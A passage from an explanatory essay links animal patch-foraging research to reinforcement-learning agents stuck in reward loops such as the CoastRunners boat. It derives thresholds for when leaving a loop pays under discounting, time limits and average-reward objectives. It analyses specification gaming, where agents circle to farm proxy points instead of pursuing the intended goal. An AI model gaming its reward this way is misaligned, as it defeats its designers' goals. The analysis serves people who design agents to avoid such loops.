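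Kane and colleagues also tested whether rats show the same impatience when they choose directly between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The same quasi-hyperbolic form of discounting fitted those choices best. For three of the eight rats, discounting estimated from foraging predicted these choices better than discounting estimated from the choices themselves. But for all eight rats, discounting estimated from the delay choices predicted foraging worse than discounting estimated from foraging did.

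Monkeys provide evidence against a shared bias. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) mixed foraging decisions and delay choices in the same sessions with four rhesus monkeys. The monkeys were much more patient when foraging. A foraging equation with no adjustable parameters fitted their departures well, while the discount rate from their delay choices fitted them badly. A monkey that was unusually impatient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be impatient in the other.

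Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons failed partly because the models of delay choices counted only the next reward. When they included all future rewards, the model fit delay choices better but did not predict foraging better, and its predictions got worse for six of the eight rats. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the idea that rats discount while foraging than to the idea that one discount rate governs everything an animal does. Discounting lengthens stays, so it also can't explain why the large sample of rats left too early after long travel.

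### Variable departures

Foragers rarely stay in two identical patches for exactly the same time, and this variability could make longer stays worthwhile. In the worked example with 50 steps of travel, the best time to leave is after 86 steps, and leaving 43 steps too early lowers the reward rate more than twice as much as leaving 43 steps too late. A forager that can't time its departure precisely should therefore aim to stay longer than 86 steps. If half its stays last 40 steps longer than intended and half last 40 steps shorter, it should aim for about 99 steps.

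Cash-Padgett and Hayden made this argument in 2020, using data from rhesus monkeys on a computerised foraging task. The monkeys' stays varied a great deal, and in simulations that much variation lengthened the best average stay. Some overstaying that looks like a mistake may therefore be a sensible allowance for imprecision. In the example, though, the allowance is only 13 steps, or 15 percent, so it is unlikely to account for rats that took about twice the best number of harvests.

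Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, propose a different link between variability and overstaying. They reanalysed two experiments on people, with 39 and 29 participants, and Kane and colleagues' travel-time experiment on eight rats. All three groups overstayed. For a typical forager, the standard deviation of stays in the same kind of patch was 20 to 50 percent of the average stay. The variation was as large in the second half of the experiment as in the first, which suggests that lack of practice did not cause it.

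In their model, a forager decides at random at each step, with a probability that depends on the current reward r:

p(leave) = 1/(1 + e^(c + Br))

B sets how strongly reward keeps the forager in the patch, and c is a bias independent of reward. The chance of leaving reaches one half when the reward has fallen to −c/B, so when c is negative, a forager with a larger B stays until the reward is lower. Scholey and colleagues found that c was negative for nearly everyone, and that the best fit kept c the same across environments and made B higher in poor ones. They suggest that foragers overstay because they set B too high for the background rate, an error that even a forager with perfect information could make.

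The model made a surprising prediction about how much the length of stays should vary. When rewards decayed exponentially, as in both human experiments, people's stays should vary by the same amount in every kind of patch, although the average stay differed. When rewards fell by a constant amount, as they did for the rats, stays should vary more in rich environments. The data showed both patterns. This is good evidence that departures are partly random, but the model explains overstaying less completely, since it doesn't show why B should be too high. It also has no term for when the reward arrives within a harvest, so it would not predict the 2.3-harvest difference that Kane and colleagues got by moving 3 seconds of waiting.

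An artificial agent with a stochastic policy also chooses at random at each step, often by a similar formula. Variation in how long it stays in patches doesn't by itself show that it is uncertain about anything.

### Reasonable caution

Overstaying might also be a reasonable response to an unfamiliar environment. Harhen and Bornstein argued in 2023 that a forager must learn what kinds of patches exist as well as their average quality. In their model, the forager infers these kinds from experience and discounts future rewards more heavily when it is less sure of the kinds. A forager that reasons well in this way can still overstay by the standard of the theorem, which assumes full knowledge. People in their experiment adjusted to the richness of the environment, and to how it changed, in ways that agreed with the model.

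Some theory and animal data also suggest that uncertainty contributes to overstaying. Kilpatrick and colleagues show that an ideal forager learns high rates of reward faster than low ones, because a find carries more information than a stretch without one, so it is slow to recognise poor surroundings. In *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*, Webb, Steffan and colleagues varied travel times and the speed of depletion for mice. The mice's stays were consistent with the theorem once the researchers accounted for how the animals kept updating their estimates of the environment. But uncertainty alone shouldn't make well-practised foragers overstay, and Kane and colleagues' rats still did so after five days of training in each condition.

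Carmel and Ben-Haim go further and doubt that animals maximise their gain at all. They suggest that animals satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficing forager picks the option that will still provide the minimum food it needs to survive if its estimates are badly wrong.

Suppose a forager has 100 minutes left. It expects to gain 4 joules a minute if it stays and 5 if it moves, but moving uses 50 joules. It therefore expects a total of 400 joules from staying and 450 from moving, so a forager maximising its expected gain would move. If it needs only 150 joules, however, staying is safer, because it would still get enough if the true rate were 62.5 percent below its estimate, compared with 60 percent if it moved. If it needs 300 joules, the margins are 25 percent for staying and 30 percent for moving, so it should move.

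Carmel and Ben-Haim count the 19 studies in which foragers overstayed as support for their model, but this support is weak because the same studies would equally support any explanation of overstaying. The example points to a more specific prediction, that an animal in greater need should leave sooner. The reviewed studies do not test this well because nobody measured the animals' minimum needs. Carmel and Ben-Haim inferred that needs were low because no animal died under the laboratory conditions, but some of these animals were kept hungry, at 80 to 90 percent of their normal weight. Like the variability models, their model does not explain why a short wait before a reward should matter more than the same wait after it.

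Discounting, uncertainty and random leaving could all cause the same forager to overstay. In rats, the evidence is strongest for discounting, because Kane and colleagues changed the timing of rewards while holding constant everything that matters to the theorem. No comparable experiment shows how much of the remaining overstaying comes from uncertainty or caution.

### Food that grows back

In nearly all the experiments above, a forager that leaves a patch finds a full one next, no matter what it did before. An agent in an exploit loop keeps returning to the same few places, and what it finds there can depend on how long it has been away. In a 2019 review, Hall-McMaster and Luyckx argued that laboratory tasks should let animals return to earlier patches and let patches refill at different rates. The Psychonomic Society's *Eating here or searching there* reports that much of the earlier research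 had not let subjects choose where to go.

Charnov, Orians and Hyatt pointed out in 1976 that a predator makes food scarcer around it, both by eating prey and by alarming the rest, and that the area recovers after the predator leaves. The predator therefore has to decide when to return as well as when to leave. In 1990 Possingham and Houston modelled a forager with a territory whose patches renew themselves. Such a forager can't treat the gain curve as fixed, because how much it takes today affects how much it will find on the next visit.

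Circling the same sites can be the best plan. Suppose three sites each refill steadily from zero to one point in 30 steps and then stop. A forager that visits all three every 30 steps collects 3 points per circuit, or 0.1 points per step. If it completes the circuit in 15 steps, it finds half a point at each site and still earns 0.1 points per step, because it can't collect more than the sites produce. If a circuit takes 60 steps, each site is full half the time and the rate drops to 0.05. As long as the circuit takes no more than 30 steps and no other plan earns more than 0.1 points per step, the forager should keep circling indefinitely.

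This also changes what counts as a patch. The forager leaves each site as soon as it is empty, as is optimal under the marginal value theorem, but the circuit never runs down. Likewise, the boat in CoastRunners leaves each target as soon as it has hit it, so if it overstays anywhere, it is in the lagoon as a whole.

Pied wagtails wintering along the Thames near Oxford have a territory of this kind. Davies and Houston described their behaviour in 1981. The river keeps washing insects onto the banks, and a wagtail that owns a stretch walks up one side and back down the other, picking them off. By the time it returns to where it began, about 40 minutes later on average, more insects have washed up. An intruder doesn't know which parts the owner has just searched, so it often lands on a depleted part and finds little.

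The wagtails also adjust to changes in the food supply. On days with plenty of insects, an owner may tolerate a second bird, called a satellite, which helps to drive off intruders. The two birds walk the circuit about half a lap apart, so food has only half as long to build up before the next bird arrives. When food on the territory is scarce, the owner feeds with flocks elsewhere and returns occasionally to defend the river bank. Because the owner stops circling when the circuit yields too little food, its circling is not merely a habit.

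Many bees and hummingbirds visit flowers in a regular order, which biologists call traplining. Lihoreau and colleagues showed in 2012 how bumblebees develop such a route, using five artificial flowers set out in a pentagon with 50-metre sides. The bees tried only about 20 of the 120 possible orders before settling on a short route. They learned this loop by trial and error, without comparing all the possibilities, so a stable loop need not be the best one available.

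Hummingbirds can also learn how fast a particular flower refills. In 2006 Henderson and colleagues gave wild rufous hummingbirds eight artificial flowers. The researchers refilled four of the flowers 10 minutes after a bird emptied them and the other four after 20 minutes. The birds returned sooner to the flowers that refilled faster. The CoastRunners boat likewise arrived just as its targets reappeared, although the hummingbirds had to track several flowers on two schedules.

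People take refill into account when they can. Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, had participants move among the same three sites, which refilled at different rates. When participants could choose where to go next, they visited the fast-refilling sites more often, left each site while it still held more reward and earned more overall. The model that best fitted their decisions combined the background rate with the reward expected at the other sites. A single background rate is too crude a standard for leaving when a forager knows that a particular site has had time to refill.

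Other researchers have begun to use refilling patches with animals. In *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (2025), mice went back and forth between two ports. One gave water less often the longer a mouse stayed, and it refilled while the mouse collected a fixed number of rewards at the other. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (2026), macaques moved freely among three boxes where juice became available after a random delay, and pressing too soon restarted the delay. In the basic version of the task, the chance of juice becoming available in the next second is always the same, so restarting loses nothing on average. If the delay had a fixed length, a monkey that always came back a little too early would never get any juice. An agent circling among targets on such timers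 would have to learn to circle more slowly, and its reward rate would depend on how the designer programmed the refill.

Zeraati, Poo and Dayan (2025) have started to work out the best policy for patches that refill at different speeds, using reinforcement learning that maximises average reward per step without discounting.

These animals benefit directly from the food they collect on the circuit, whereas an agent's points are only a proxy. Research on refilling patches can therefore show that a loop is a good way to earn reward, but not whether the reward was well chosen.

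### A reward that does not run down

Even a patch that refills limits how fast an animal can feed, and the animal eventually gets full and stops. Electrical stimulation of the brain comes closer to a reward without limits. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for weak electrical pulses to certain parts of their brains. Each press of a lever that delivers these pulses gives the same reward, and the rat doesn't get full.

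In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy made rats choose between brain stimulation and food. The rats could get food only by pressing a lever during a limited period each day. The researchers then added a second lever that delivered stimulation during the same period. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that time on stimulation that they didn't eat enough to survive, while rats with electrodes in the septal area continued to eat enough. A reward that never runs down therefore did not by itself make the rats neglect food. The effect also depended on where the electrodes were, and probably on how rewarding the stimulation was.

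The short daily period was important too. Valenstein and Beer reported in 1964 that rats with continuous access to stimulation pressed for it day after day but took breaks to eat, groom and sleep. When food is always available, a rat can press for hours and eat later. When food and stimulation are both available for only a short time, pressing the lever for one leaves less time to press for the other.

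The case resembles an exploit loop in that the reward rate stays constant. The animal also works for something other than what its reward system presumably evolved to promote, much as a proxy reward can diverge from a designer's goal.

However, the starving rats were neglecting their need for food, whereas the CoastRunners boat had no such need. Even a rat that cared only about stimulation would get more of it by eating enough to stay alive and keep pressing. The rats' behaviour looks like an extreme case of favouring immediate reward.

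The rewards also reach the rat and the boat by different routes. The electrode acts directly on the rat's brain, bypassing the senses that normally detect food. The boat hit real targets in its game and received the points the rules assigned to them. An agent that altered its own reward signal would be more like the rat. The boat is more like the wagtail on its river bank, because both collect a reward that their surroundings keep replacing, and both gain by leaving only if something else offers more reward.

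## Calculating whether leaving the loop pays

A designer can calculate whether an agent gains by leaving a loop from four measurements and the agent's objective. The objective matters as much as the measurements because, for the same loop and goal, leaving can be better at one discount factor and staying at another. The thresholds here come from a simple model, which assumes that the loop gives reward at a steady rate and that the agent can always reach the goal. They describe the best policy for a given objective, but an agent may not learn that policy if it never reaches the goal during training.

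### What to measure

Start with the loop's reward per step, r. Suppose the loop passes k targets worth v points each and takes L steps to complete, and each target reappears s steps after the agent hits it. Then

r = kv/max(L, s)

The larger of L and s matters because the agent can't collect targets faster than they return. With three targets worth 1 point each, a 20-step circuit and a 30-step refill, the agent does best by slowing down to collect 3 points every 30 steps, or 0.1 per step. If it keeps circling at full speed, it finds the targets missing on every second lap and earns 3 points every 40 steps, or 0.075 per step.

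*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simpler case, the Boat Race, based on CoastRunners. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can do this every second step by stepping on and off one tile, so r is 1.5 before any penalty for moving.

The travel time D is the number of steps from the loop to the goal. It should be counted in agent decisions rather than video frames, because γ applies once per decision. G is the reward the learning algorithm receives for reaching the goal, after any rescaling. If the trip sometimes fails, G should be multiplied by the chance of success.

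The designer also needs to know what happens after the agent reaches the goal. The episode may end, the agent may be able to earn the same reward again, or it may be free to return to the loop. Even with r, D and G unchanged, which of these happens can determine whether leaving earns more reward than staying.

### The leaving rule for a discounting agent

Suppose first that the patch's reward declines. Let W be the value of leaving, which is the discounted return from the moment the agent sets out, including the unrewarded travel and everything after it. Let r(t) be the reward for one more step in the patch.

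An agent that leaves now gets W. One that takes another step and then leaves gets r(t) + γW, because the delay multiplies everything that comes later by γ. Staying is better if r(t) + γW is greater than W, which means

r(t) > (1 − γ)W

The agent should therefore leave when its current reward falls below (1 − γ)W, where W is the value of leaving. A reward of (1 − γ)W at every step forever has a total discounted value of W, so the rule compares the patch's current reward with the constant reward per step that would be as valuable as leaving.

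Looking one step ahead is enough here because the patch only gets worse and W stays the same. If the reward might rise again, as it did for the woodpeckers searching dowels, the agent also has to compare W with longer plans.

Wispinski and colleagues made the same comparison numerically to find how long a discounting agent should stay in a patch. They simulated about 5,000 steps of future foraging, once with the agent leaving immediately and once with it leaving one step later. The best time to leave was when the two returns were equal.

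The rule also fits a more general one. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about timing in biology, economics and machine learning, and shows that an agent should wait while a reward is growing faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. For example, if a prize starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 should wait about 100 steps. By then the prize is growing by 1 percent per step, which is about the agent's discount rate.

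The goal outside a loop usually doesn't grow in value while the agent waits, but the loop rewards the agent for waiting, much as a share pays a dividend. Dividing the leaving rule by W gives r(t)/W > 1 − γ, so the agent should stay while the loop's reward, as a fraction of the value of leaving, exceeds the discount per step. Tannira and Bettencourt do not work through foraging choices.

### From discounting to the marginal value theorem

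If a forager goes from patch to patch forever, the discounted value W grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but (1 − γ)W approaches the average reward per step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give this standard result in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. In a foraging world, that average is the background rate, so in this limit the leaving rule becomes the marginal value theorem.

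*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a construction that helps explain this result. If the world resets to its starting state with probability 1 − γ at each step, a run between resets lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and its expected total reward equals the discounted value. Dividing the total by the length gives an average reward per step of (1 − γ) times the discounted value. As γ approaches 1, resets become so rare that they hardly affect the average.

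The worked example of the marginal value theorem shows how quickly the two rules converge. Its patches start at 1/30 of a point per step, their reward falls at a rate λ = 0.01, and travel takes τ = 50 steps. Write δ for −ln γ, the discount rate in continuous time, and a for the starting reward. The discounted reward from a visit of t steps is

P = a(1 − e^(−(λ+δ)t))/(λ + δ)

A new visit begins every t + τ steps, so the value on arriving at a fresh patch is P/(1 − e^(−δ(t+τ))). The value of leaving is this amount multiplied by e^(−δτ) for the trip. Setting the current reward, ae^(−λt), equal to δW and simplifying gives

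δe^(λt) + λe^(−δt) = (λ + δ)e^(δτ)

When δ is very small, this becomes e^(λt) − 1 − λt = λτ, the theorem's equation for this patch. Solving the full equation for several discount factors gives the stay lengths below, which match a step-by-step calculation to the nearest step.

| Discount factor | Best stay (steps) | Long-run rate (points per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 536 | 0.0057 |
| 0.95 | 274 | 0.0096 |
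| 0.99 | 109 | 0.0139 |
| 0.999 | 88 | 0.0141 |
| No discounting | 86 | 0.0141 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 should stay 23 steps longer than the theorem prescribes. The extra time is optimal under the agent's objective, although an ecologist would call it overstaying, and it reduces the long-run rate by less than 2 percent. At γ = 0.9 the agent should stay until the patch is almost empty, which reduces the long-run rate by 60 percent. It still leaves eventually because the reward in the patch keeps falling towards zero.

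### A goal that ends the episode

A steady loop never gets worse, so the agent has no reason to stay for a while and then go. If it loops forever, its discounted return is r/(1 − γ). If it leaves at once for a terminal goal, it gets γ^D × G. Suppose instead that it loops for n steps before leaving. Its return is then

(1 − γⁿ) × r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × γ^D × G

This is a weighted average of the other two returns, so it can't exceed the larger of them. If no time limit applies, the agent should therefore leave at once or never. It should leave only if

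G/r > 1/(γ^D(1 − γ))

The ratio G/r is the number of looping steps that would earn as much as the goal, before discounting. For a goal 100 steps away, the threshold depends on γ as follows.

| Discount factor | Value now of 1 point at the goal | Value of looping forever at 1 point per step | G/r needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 10 | 376,500 |
| 0.98 | 0.133 | 50 | 377 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 100 | 273 |
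| 0.995 | 0.606 | 200 | 330 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

The last column is the third divided by the second. At γ = 0.99, for example, a goal worth 273 points has a discounted value of 100 points, the same as the loop.

As an agent becomes more patient, it first becomes more willing to travel to a distant goal, then less willing. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the goal almost 14,000 times as valuable at the moment of decision, while the loop becomes only 10 times as valuable. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the goal only about 2.5 times as valuable, while the loop again becomes 10 times as valuable. By then most of the goal's value already counts, so extra patience mainly adds value from future looping.

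Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction has probability γ of continuing at each step (Dewanto and Gallagher; Tannira and Bettencourt). At γ = 0.99, the agent has a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step trip, while staying in the loop would give it about 100 more steps on average. At γ = 0.999, the chance of completing the trip rises to 90 percent, but the loop would also last longer, about 1,000 steps on average.

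The threshold is lowest where γ^D(1 − γ) is greatest. Setting the derivative to zero gives D(1 − γ) = γ, or

γ = D/(D + 1)

For D = 100 this is about 0.9901, so the common setting of 0.99 is almost ideal for a trip of this length. The lowest threshold is (D + 1)(1 + 1/D)^D, which is about 2.7 times D for long trips. The reward for reaching a terminal goal must therefore be at least 2.7 times what the loop would yield during the trip, or leaving won't be worthwhile under any discount factor.

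For a longer trip, γ = 0.99 can be far from ideal. To justify leaving the loop, a goal 450 steps away must be worth about 9,200 steps of looping at γ = 0.99, but only about 1,225 at γ = 0.9978, the discount factor that minimizes this threshold. Each extra step of travel multiplies the threshold by 1/γ, so overestimating the distance D by ten steps raises it by about 11 percent at γ = 0.99 and nearly triples it at γ = 0.9.

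If the goal is worth 300 steps of looping and lies 100 steps away, the agent should leave only if γ is between about 0.985 and 0.994. A designer who sees the agent looping at γ = 0.98 could stop the looping by raising γ to 0.99, but raising it to 0.999 would make the agent loop again.

Researchers had already found that an optimal policy can disappear and return as γ rises. An example in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) includes a choice between 1 point immediately and an option that gives 6 points after one step and takes away 8 after two. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between one quarter and one half. A less patient agent discounts the 6 points too heavily to choose it, and a more patient one rejects it because of the later loss. With a terminal goal, the loop reward that the agent gives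 up has the same effect as that later loss. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that two policies can alternate as the better choice any number of times as γ rises.

The formula approximates the loop as a steady flow of r points per step, but real loops give points in lumps. If a target gives 1 point every 10 steps, r is 0.1 and the formula gives the loop a value of 10 points when γ = 0.99. The exact value is 10.46 points just before a hit and 9.55 just after one. This difference matters only when the decision is close, in which case the agent should leave just after a hit, as the counting foragers tended to do.

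### A goal that can be reached again

If the agent carries on after the goal, the future beyond it adds to the value of leaving. Let F be the discounted value of everything after the goal, measured at the moment the agent reaches it. Leaving then pays if

γ^D(G + F) > r/(1 − γ)

A terminal goal has F = 0. For a repeatable goal that the agent can reach again every D steps, the total value of leaving is γ^D × G/(1 − γ^D), and the condition becomes

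G/r > (1 − γ^D)/(γ^D(1 − γ))

This threshold is exactly 1/(1 − γ) lower than the threshold for a terminal goal. The difference is the discounted number of future steps that the agent no longer gives up by finishing. As γ rises, the threshold keeps falling toward D.

Suppose D = 100, G = 200 and r = 1. Reaching the goal repeatedly earns 2 points per step in the long run, twice as much as the loop. At γ = 0.98, pursuing the goal is worth 31 points and looping is worth 50, so the agent should loop. At γ = 0.99, the values are 115 and 100, so it should leave. The better choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.988. If reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent should never leave, because 200 is below 273, the smallest terminal reward that could justify leaving.

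Some goals pay only once but let the agent go back to the loop afterwards. If the return trip takes another E steps, the agent should leave when

G/r > (1 − γ^(D+E))/(γ^D(1 − γ))

As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches D + E, because a patient agent gives up only the loop reward it would have earned during the round trip. The table compares all three cases for a goal 100 steps away. In cases with a return trip, that trip also takes 100 steps.

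| Discount factor | Goal ends the episode | Goal pays once, then back to the loop | Goal pays every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 376,500 | 376,500 | 376,500 |
| 0.98 | 377 | 370 | 327 |
| 0.99 | 273 | 237 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 1,105 | 200 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 10,100 | 200 | 100.5 |

At γ = 0.9, what happens after the goal hardly matters, because the agent gives almost no weight to anything 100 steps away. It matters more as γ rises. At γ = 0.999, the reward for a terminal goal must be more than ten times the reward for a repeatable one to make the agent leave the loop.

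A terminal goal is not repeatable, even though most training programs start a new episode as soon as the last one ends. The return stops at the end of the episode, so rewards in the next episode don't affect the decision to finish this one. The agent can take account of a second lap only if that lap is part of the same return.

### Time limits

Many environments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, the goal is 100 steps away, and reaching it ends the episode. Suppose also that the agent doesn't discount future rewards, which works because a finite episode has a finite total reward.

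An agent that loops for the whole episode collects 1,000r. If it can see the clock, it can instead loop for 900 steps, leave, and arrive just as time runs out, collecting 900r + G. It gives up the last 100 steps of looping, so this plan is better whenever G exceeds 100r. Leaving earlier would reduce its loop reward without increasing G.

An agent with a deterministic policy and no clock can't carry out this plan, because it leaves either during the first circle or not at all. It earns about G if it leaves and about 1,000r if it stays, so leaving is better only if G exceeds roughly 1,000r. Showing the agent the remaining time lowers this threshold by a factor of ten.

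With G = 800 and r = 1, an agent with a clock can earn 1,700 points. Without one, it earns 1,000 by looping throughout or 800 by heading straight for the goal. A stochastic policy does slightly better than either by leaving at a random time. If the agent has a 0.13 percent chance of leaving at each step, it reaches the goal in about 69 percent of episodes and earns about 1,110 points on average. A fixed chance of leaving at each step can beat permanent looping once G exceeds about 556r.

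*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses an even simpler problem to show why it helps an agent to know how much time remains. The agent can wait in one state for no reward or jump to another for 1 point, but after jumping it loses a point at every further step. The best plan is to jump just before the episode ends. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this, but one that doesn't can do no better than never jumping. In a simulated hopping task with a 300-step limit, the agent that saw the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end, when a fall no longer mattered.

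As Pardo and colleagues point out, observations that change with time, such as distance travelled, can partly replace a clock, though the position of a circling boat can't.

Discounting and a visible clock together give three possible outcomes. If leaving at once is worth more than looping forever, the agent should go immediately. Otherwise it should wait as long as it can, since looping beats leaving at every earlier moment. With D steps left, it then has to choose between r(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ) from the loop and γ^D × G from the goal. For D = 100 and γ = 0.99, the agent should

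- leave at once if G exceeds 273r;
- loop until 100 steps remain and then leave if G is between 173r and 273r;
- never leave if G is below 173r.

The lower threshold is the same as for a repeatable goal because in both cases the agent compares the goal with 100 steps of looping rather than with endless looping.

Leike and colleagues' environments show why the designer has to specify whose objective is being calculated. Episodes last at most 100 steps, each step subtracts 1 point, and some environments have a goal that gives 50 points and ends the episode. The environments don't discount rewards, but Leike and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99.

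Suppose the Boat Race loop is 20 steps from such a goal. After the step penalty, looping earns 0.5 points per step, and travel loses 1 point per step. The undiscounted score is 50 points for looping throughout, 30 for heading straight to the goal, and 70 for looping for 80 steps before leaving. An agent without a clock cannot time that departure, so it should loop throughout.

With γ = 0.99 and no time limit in its objective, the agent values the loop at 50 points and the trip at about 23, so it should again loop. If it can observe the time remaining, it should leave when 20 steps remain, because the trip is still worth 23 points and the rest of the loop only 9. The two objectives lead to the same behaviour in this example, but may not in others.

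Some time limits are a convenience in training and not part of the task. For these, Pardo and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm should add the estimated value of the state in which time ran out, as if the episode had continued. The agent then learns the best policy for a task with no time limit, so the thresholds for that case apply.

They tested this correction in a small gridworld with one goal worth 50 points, another worth 20, and episodes of three steps. A standard agent always tried to reach the nearer goal, even when too little time remained. With the correction, the agent learned to go for the 50-point goal.

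Without the correction, an agent that can't see the clock treats the time limit as a random chance that the episode ends. If it loops throughout 1,000-step episodes, that chance is 1 in 1,000 at each step. At γ = 0.99, this lowers its estimate of the loop's value from 100r to about 91r, which matters only when staying and leaving are close in value. At γ = 1, the estimate would be infinite without this chance of ending.

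### Average-reward objectives

A designer can also avoid choosing a discount factor by training the agent to maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited future. If the goal is repeatable, the agent should then leave the loop when G/D exceeds r, which is the same comparison a rate-maximising forager would make. In the example with G = 200 and D = 100, the goal yields 2 points per step and the loop yields 1, so leaving is better.

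*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues for this objective in tasks that continue indefinitely. Common methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the discounted value of each action, do not maximise average reward, and the policies they find depend on the discount factor. With the repeatable goal, for example, an agent with γ = 0.98 should settle for half the available long-run rate.

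Average reward works badly for rewards that come only once. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average ignores anything earned in a finite time. If an agent can collect a prize and then return to the loop, its long-run average is r whether or not it makes the trip, even if the prize is worth a million points. If reaching the goal ends the task, the agent earns nothing afterward, so its average is zero and any loop with a positive reward scores higher. This agrees with the discounted threshold, which rises without limit as γ approaches 1.

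Dewanto and Gallagher describe another way to model an episode that ends. The designer can add a step that returns the agent to a starting position and add up rewards across episodes, instead of treating the end as a state with no further reward. The agent can then reach a terminal goal repeatedly. If each new episode starts 100 steps from a goal worth 200 points and the reset takes one step, finishing every time averages 200/101, or about 1.98 points per step. The agent should now prefer finishing to a loop that yields 1 point per step, although the game itself hasn't changed.

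An alternative is to keep discounting but set γ high enough that the agent follows a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is one that remains optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Every finite environment has at least one. Such a policy maximises average reward and also accounts for one-off rewards that the average ignores. For the repeatable goal worth 200 points, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to leave the loop, and the agent does so for any γ above about 0.988. For a terminal goal worth 300 points, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep looping, and the agent does so for any γ above about 0.994. A high enough γ therefore doesn't ensure that the agent goes to the goal.

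Grand-Clément and Petrik prove a general upper limit on how close to 1 the discount factor γ has to be, but the limit is far too cautious for practical use. For an environment with ten states, deterministic moves and rewards of 0 or 1, their formula requires γ to be within about 10^(−154) of 1. Calculating the threshold for the particular loop and goal is much more useful.

A very high γ also slows learning. Dewanto and Gallagher demonstrate this with Q-learning in a gridworld that restarts whenever an episode ends. The lowest discount factor that led to the best long-run average reward was about 0.83. Agents trained near that value reached the best or nearly the best average faster than agents trained with higher values, while much lower values led to worse policies. A designer with a repeatable goal should therefore raise γ past the calculated threshold, but has little reason to raise it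 much further. Just above the threshold, however, staying in the loop and leaving it are worth nearly the same to the agent, so small errors in its value estimates could still keep it there.

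## What trained agents do in foraging tasks

In 2022 Wispinski and colleagues tested whether trained agents follow the discounted leaving rule in a setting close to Charnov's, where patches deplete and a fresh one is always available elsewhere. On average, their agents' leaving times matched the rule almost exactly. Researchers have since tested other learning algorithms and language models in related tasks, with more mixed results.

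### Two patches that run down

The agents moved around a flat 32-metre square with two half-spheres as patches. A patch gave 1/30 of a point at the first step and about 1 percent less at each further step, the same figures as in the worked example of the marginal value theorem. Travelling between patches gave no reward. Whenever the agent entered one patch, the other refilled completely. Patches darkened from white to black as they ran down, so the agent could see how much reward was left.

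Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The agents were neural networks with a memory layer, and they learned by trial and error without building a model of their surroundings. The patch distance in each training episode was between 5 and 12 metres. The tests used distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, and the agents did no further learning during them. An agent that stayed longer when the patches were further apart was therefore adjusting when it left within the episode, which is the kind of decision the theorem covers.

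The agents did stay longer in a patch when patches were farther apart, with each extra metre adding nearly 10 steps to the average stay. Overall, they spent about 122 steps in a patch and 58 travelling to the next.

Like many animals, the trained agents stayed in patches longer than the marginal value theorem says is optimal, by 15.8 steps on average. But the theorem ignores discounting. When the researchers recalculated the best stay with each agent's own discount factor (γ), the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. Agents with a higher γ also came closer to the theorem's optimum, with the overstay falling by about 2.8 steps, give or take 1, for each 0.001 increase in γ. The discounted rule implies a similar drop for a 50-step trip, with the best stay shortening by about 2.3 steps for each 0.001 increase between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999.

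The match is close on average, but even after the correction for discounting, the agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12. They correctly stayed longer as the distance increased, but not by enough.

The figure of 15.8 steps also depends on how the researchers applied the theorem. They calculated the background rate from the reward each agent actually earned, so wasting time lowered the reward rate at which an agent was supposed to leave. Solving the theorem for the agents' average travel time gives a best stay of about 91 steps, about 30 fewer than the agents' average stay. The discounted comparison avoids this problem because it uses measured travel times. An overstay of this size loses as little reward here as in the worked example, so the agents had little incentive to correct it during training.

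### Activity inside the network

In 2011 Hayden, Pearson and Platt recorded from single neurons in monkeys' cingulate cortex during a computerised patch-foraging task. The neurons' activity rose more steeply before early departures than before late ones. When travel took longer, it rose more slowly and had to rise further before the monkey left. This resembles Davidson and El Hady's model, in which evidence accumulates towards a threshold.

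Wispinski and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the memory layer of their agents, mainly in one agent over 3,790 patch visits. The activity of some units rose more steeply before early departures. In the unit they describe most fully, the rise was steeper for 19 consecutive steps soon after the agent entered the patch. When the patches were further apart, this unit's activity also changed more between entry and exit, as if the threshold had moved. However, its slope did not change with distance, whereas the monkeys' neurons changed in both respects.

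The link between slope and departure was also weak. At the twentieth step the correlation was −0.12, so the slope accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in whether the agent left early or late. The researchers did not test whether altering a unit's activity changed when the agent left, and they caution that their agents may not use an accumulation mechanism at all. An agent that can see a patch darkening could instead leave when the patch reaches a certain shade.

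### Does a world model make the difference?

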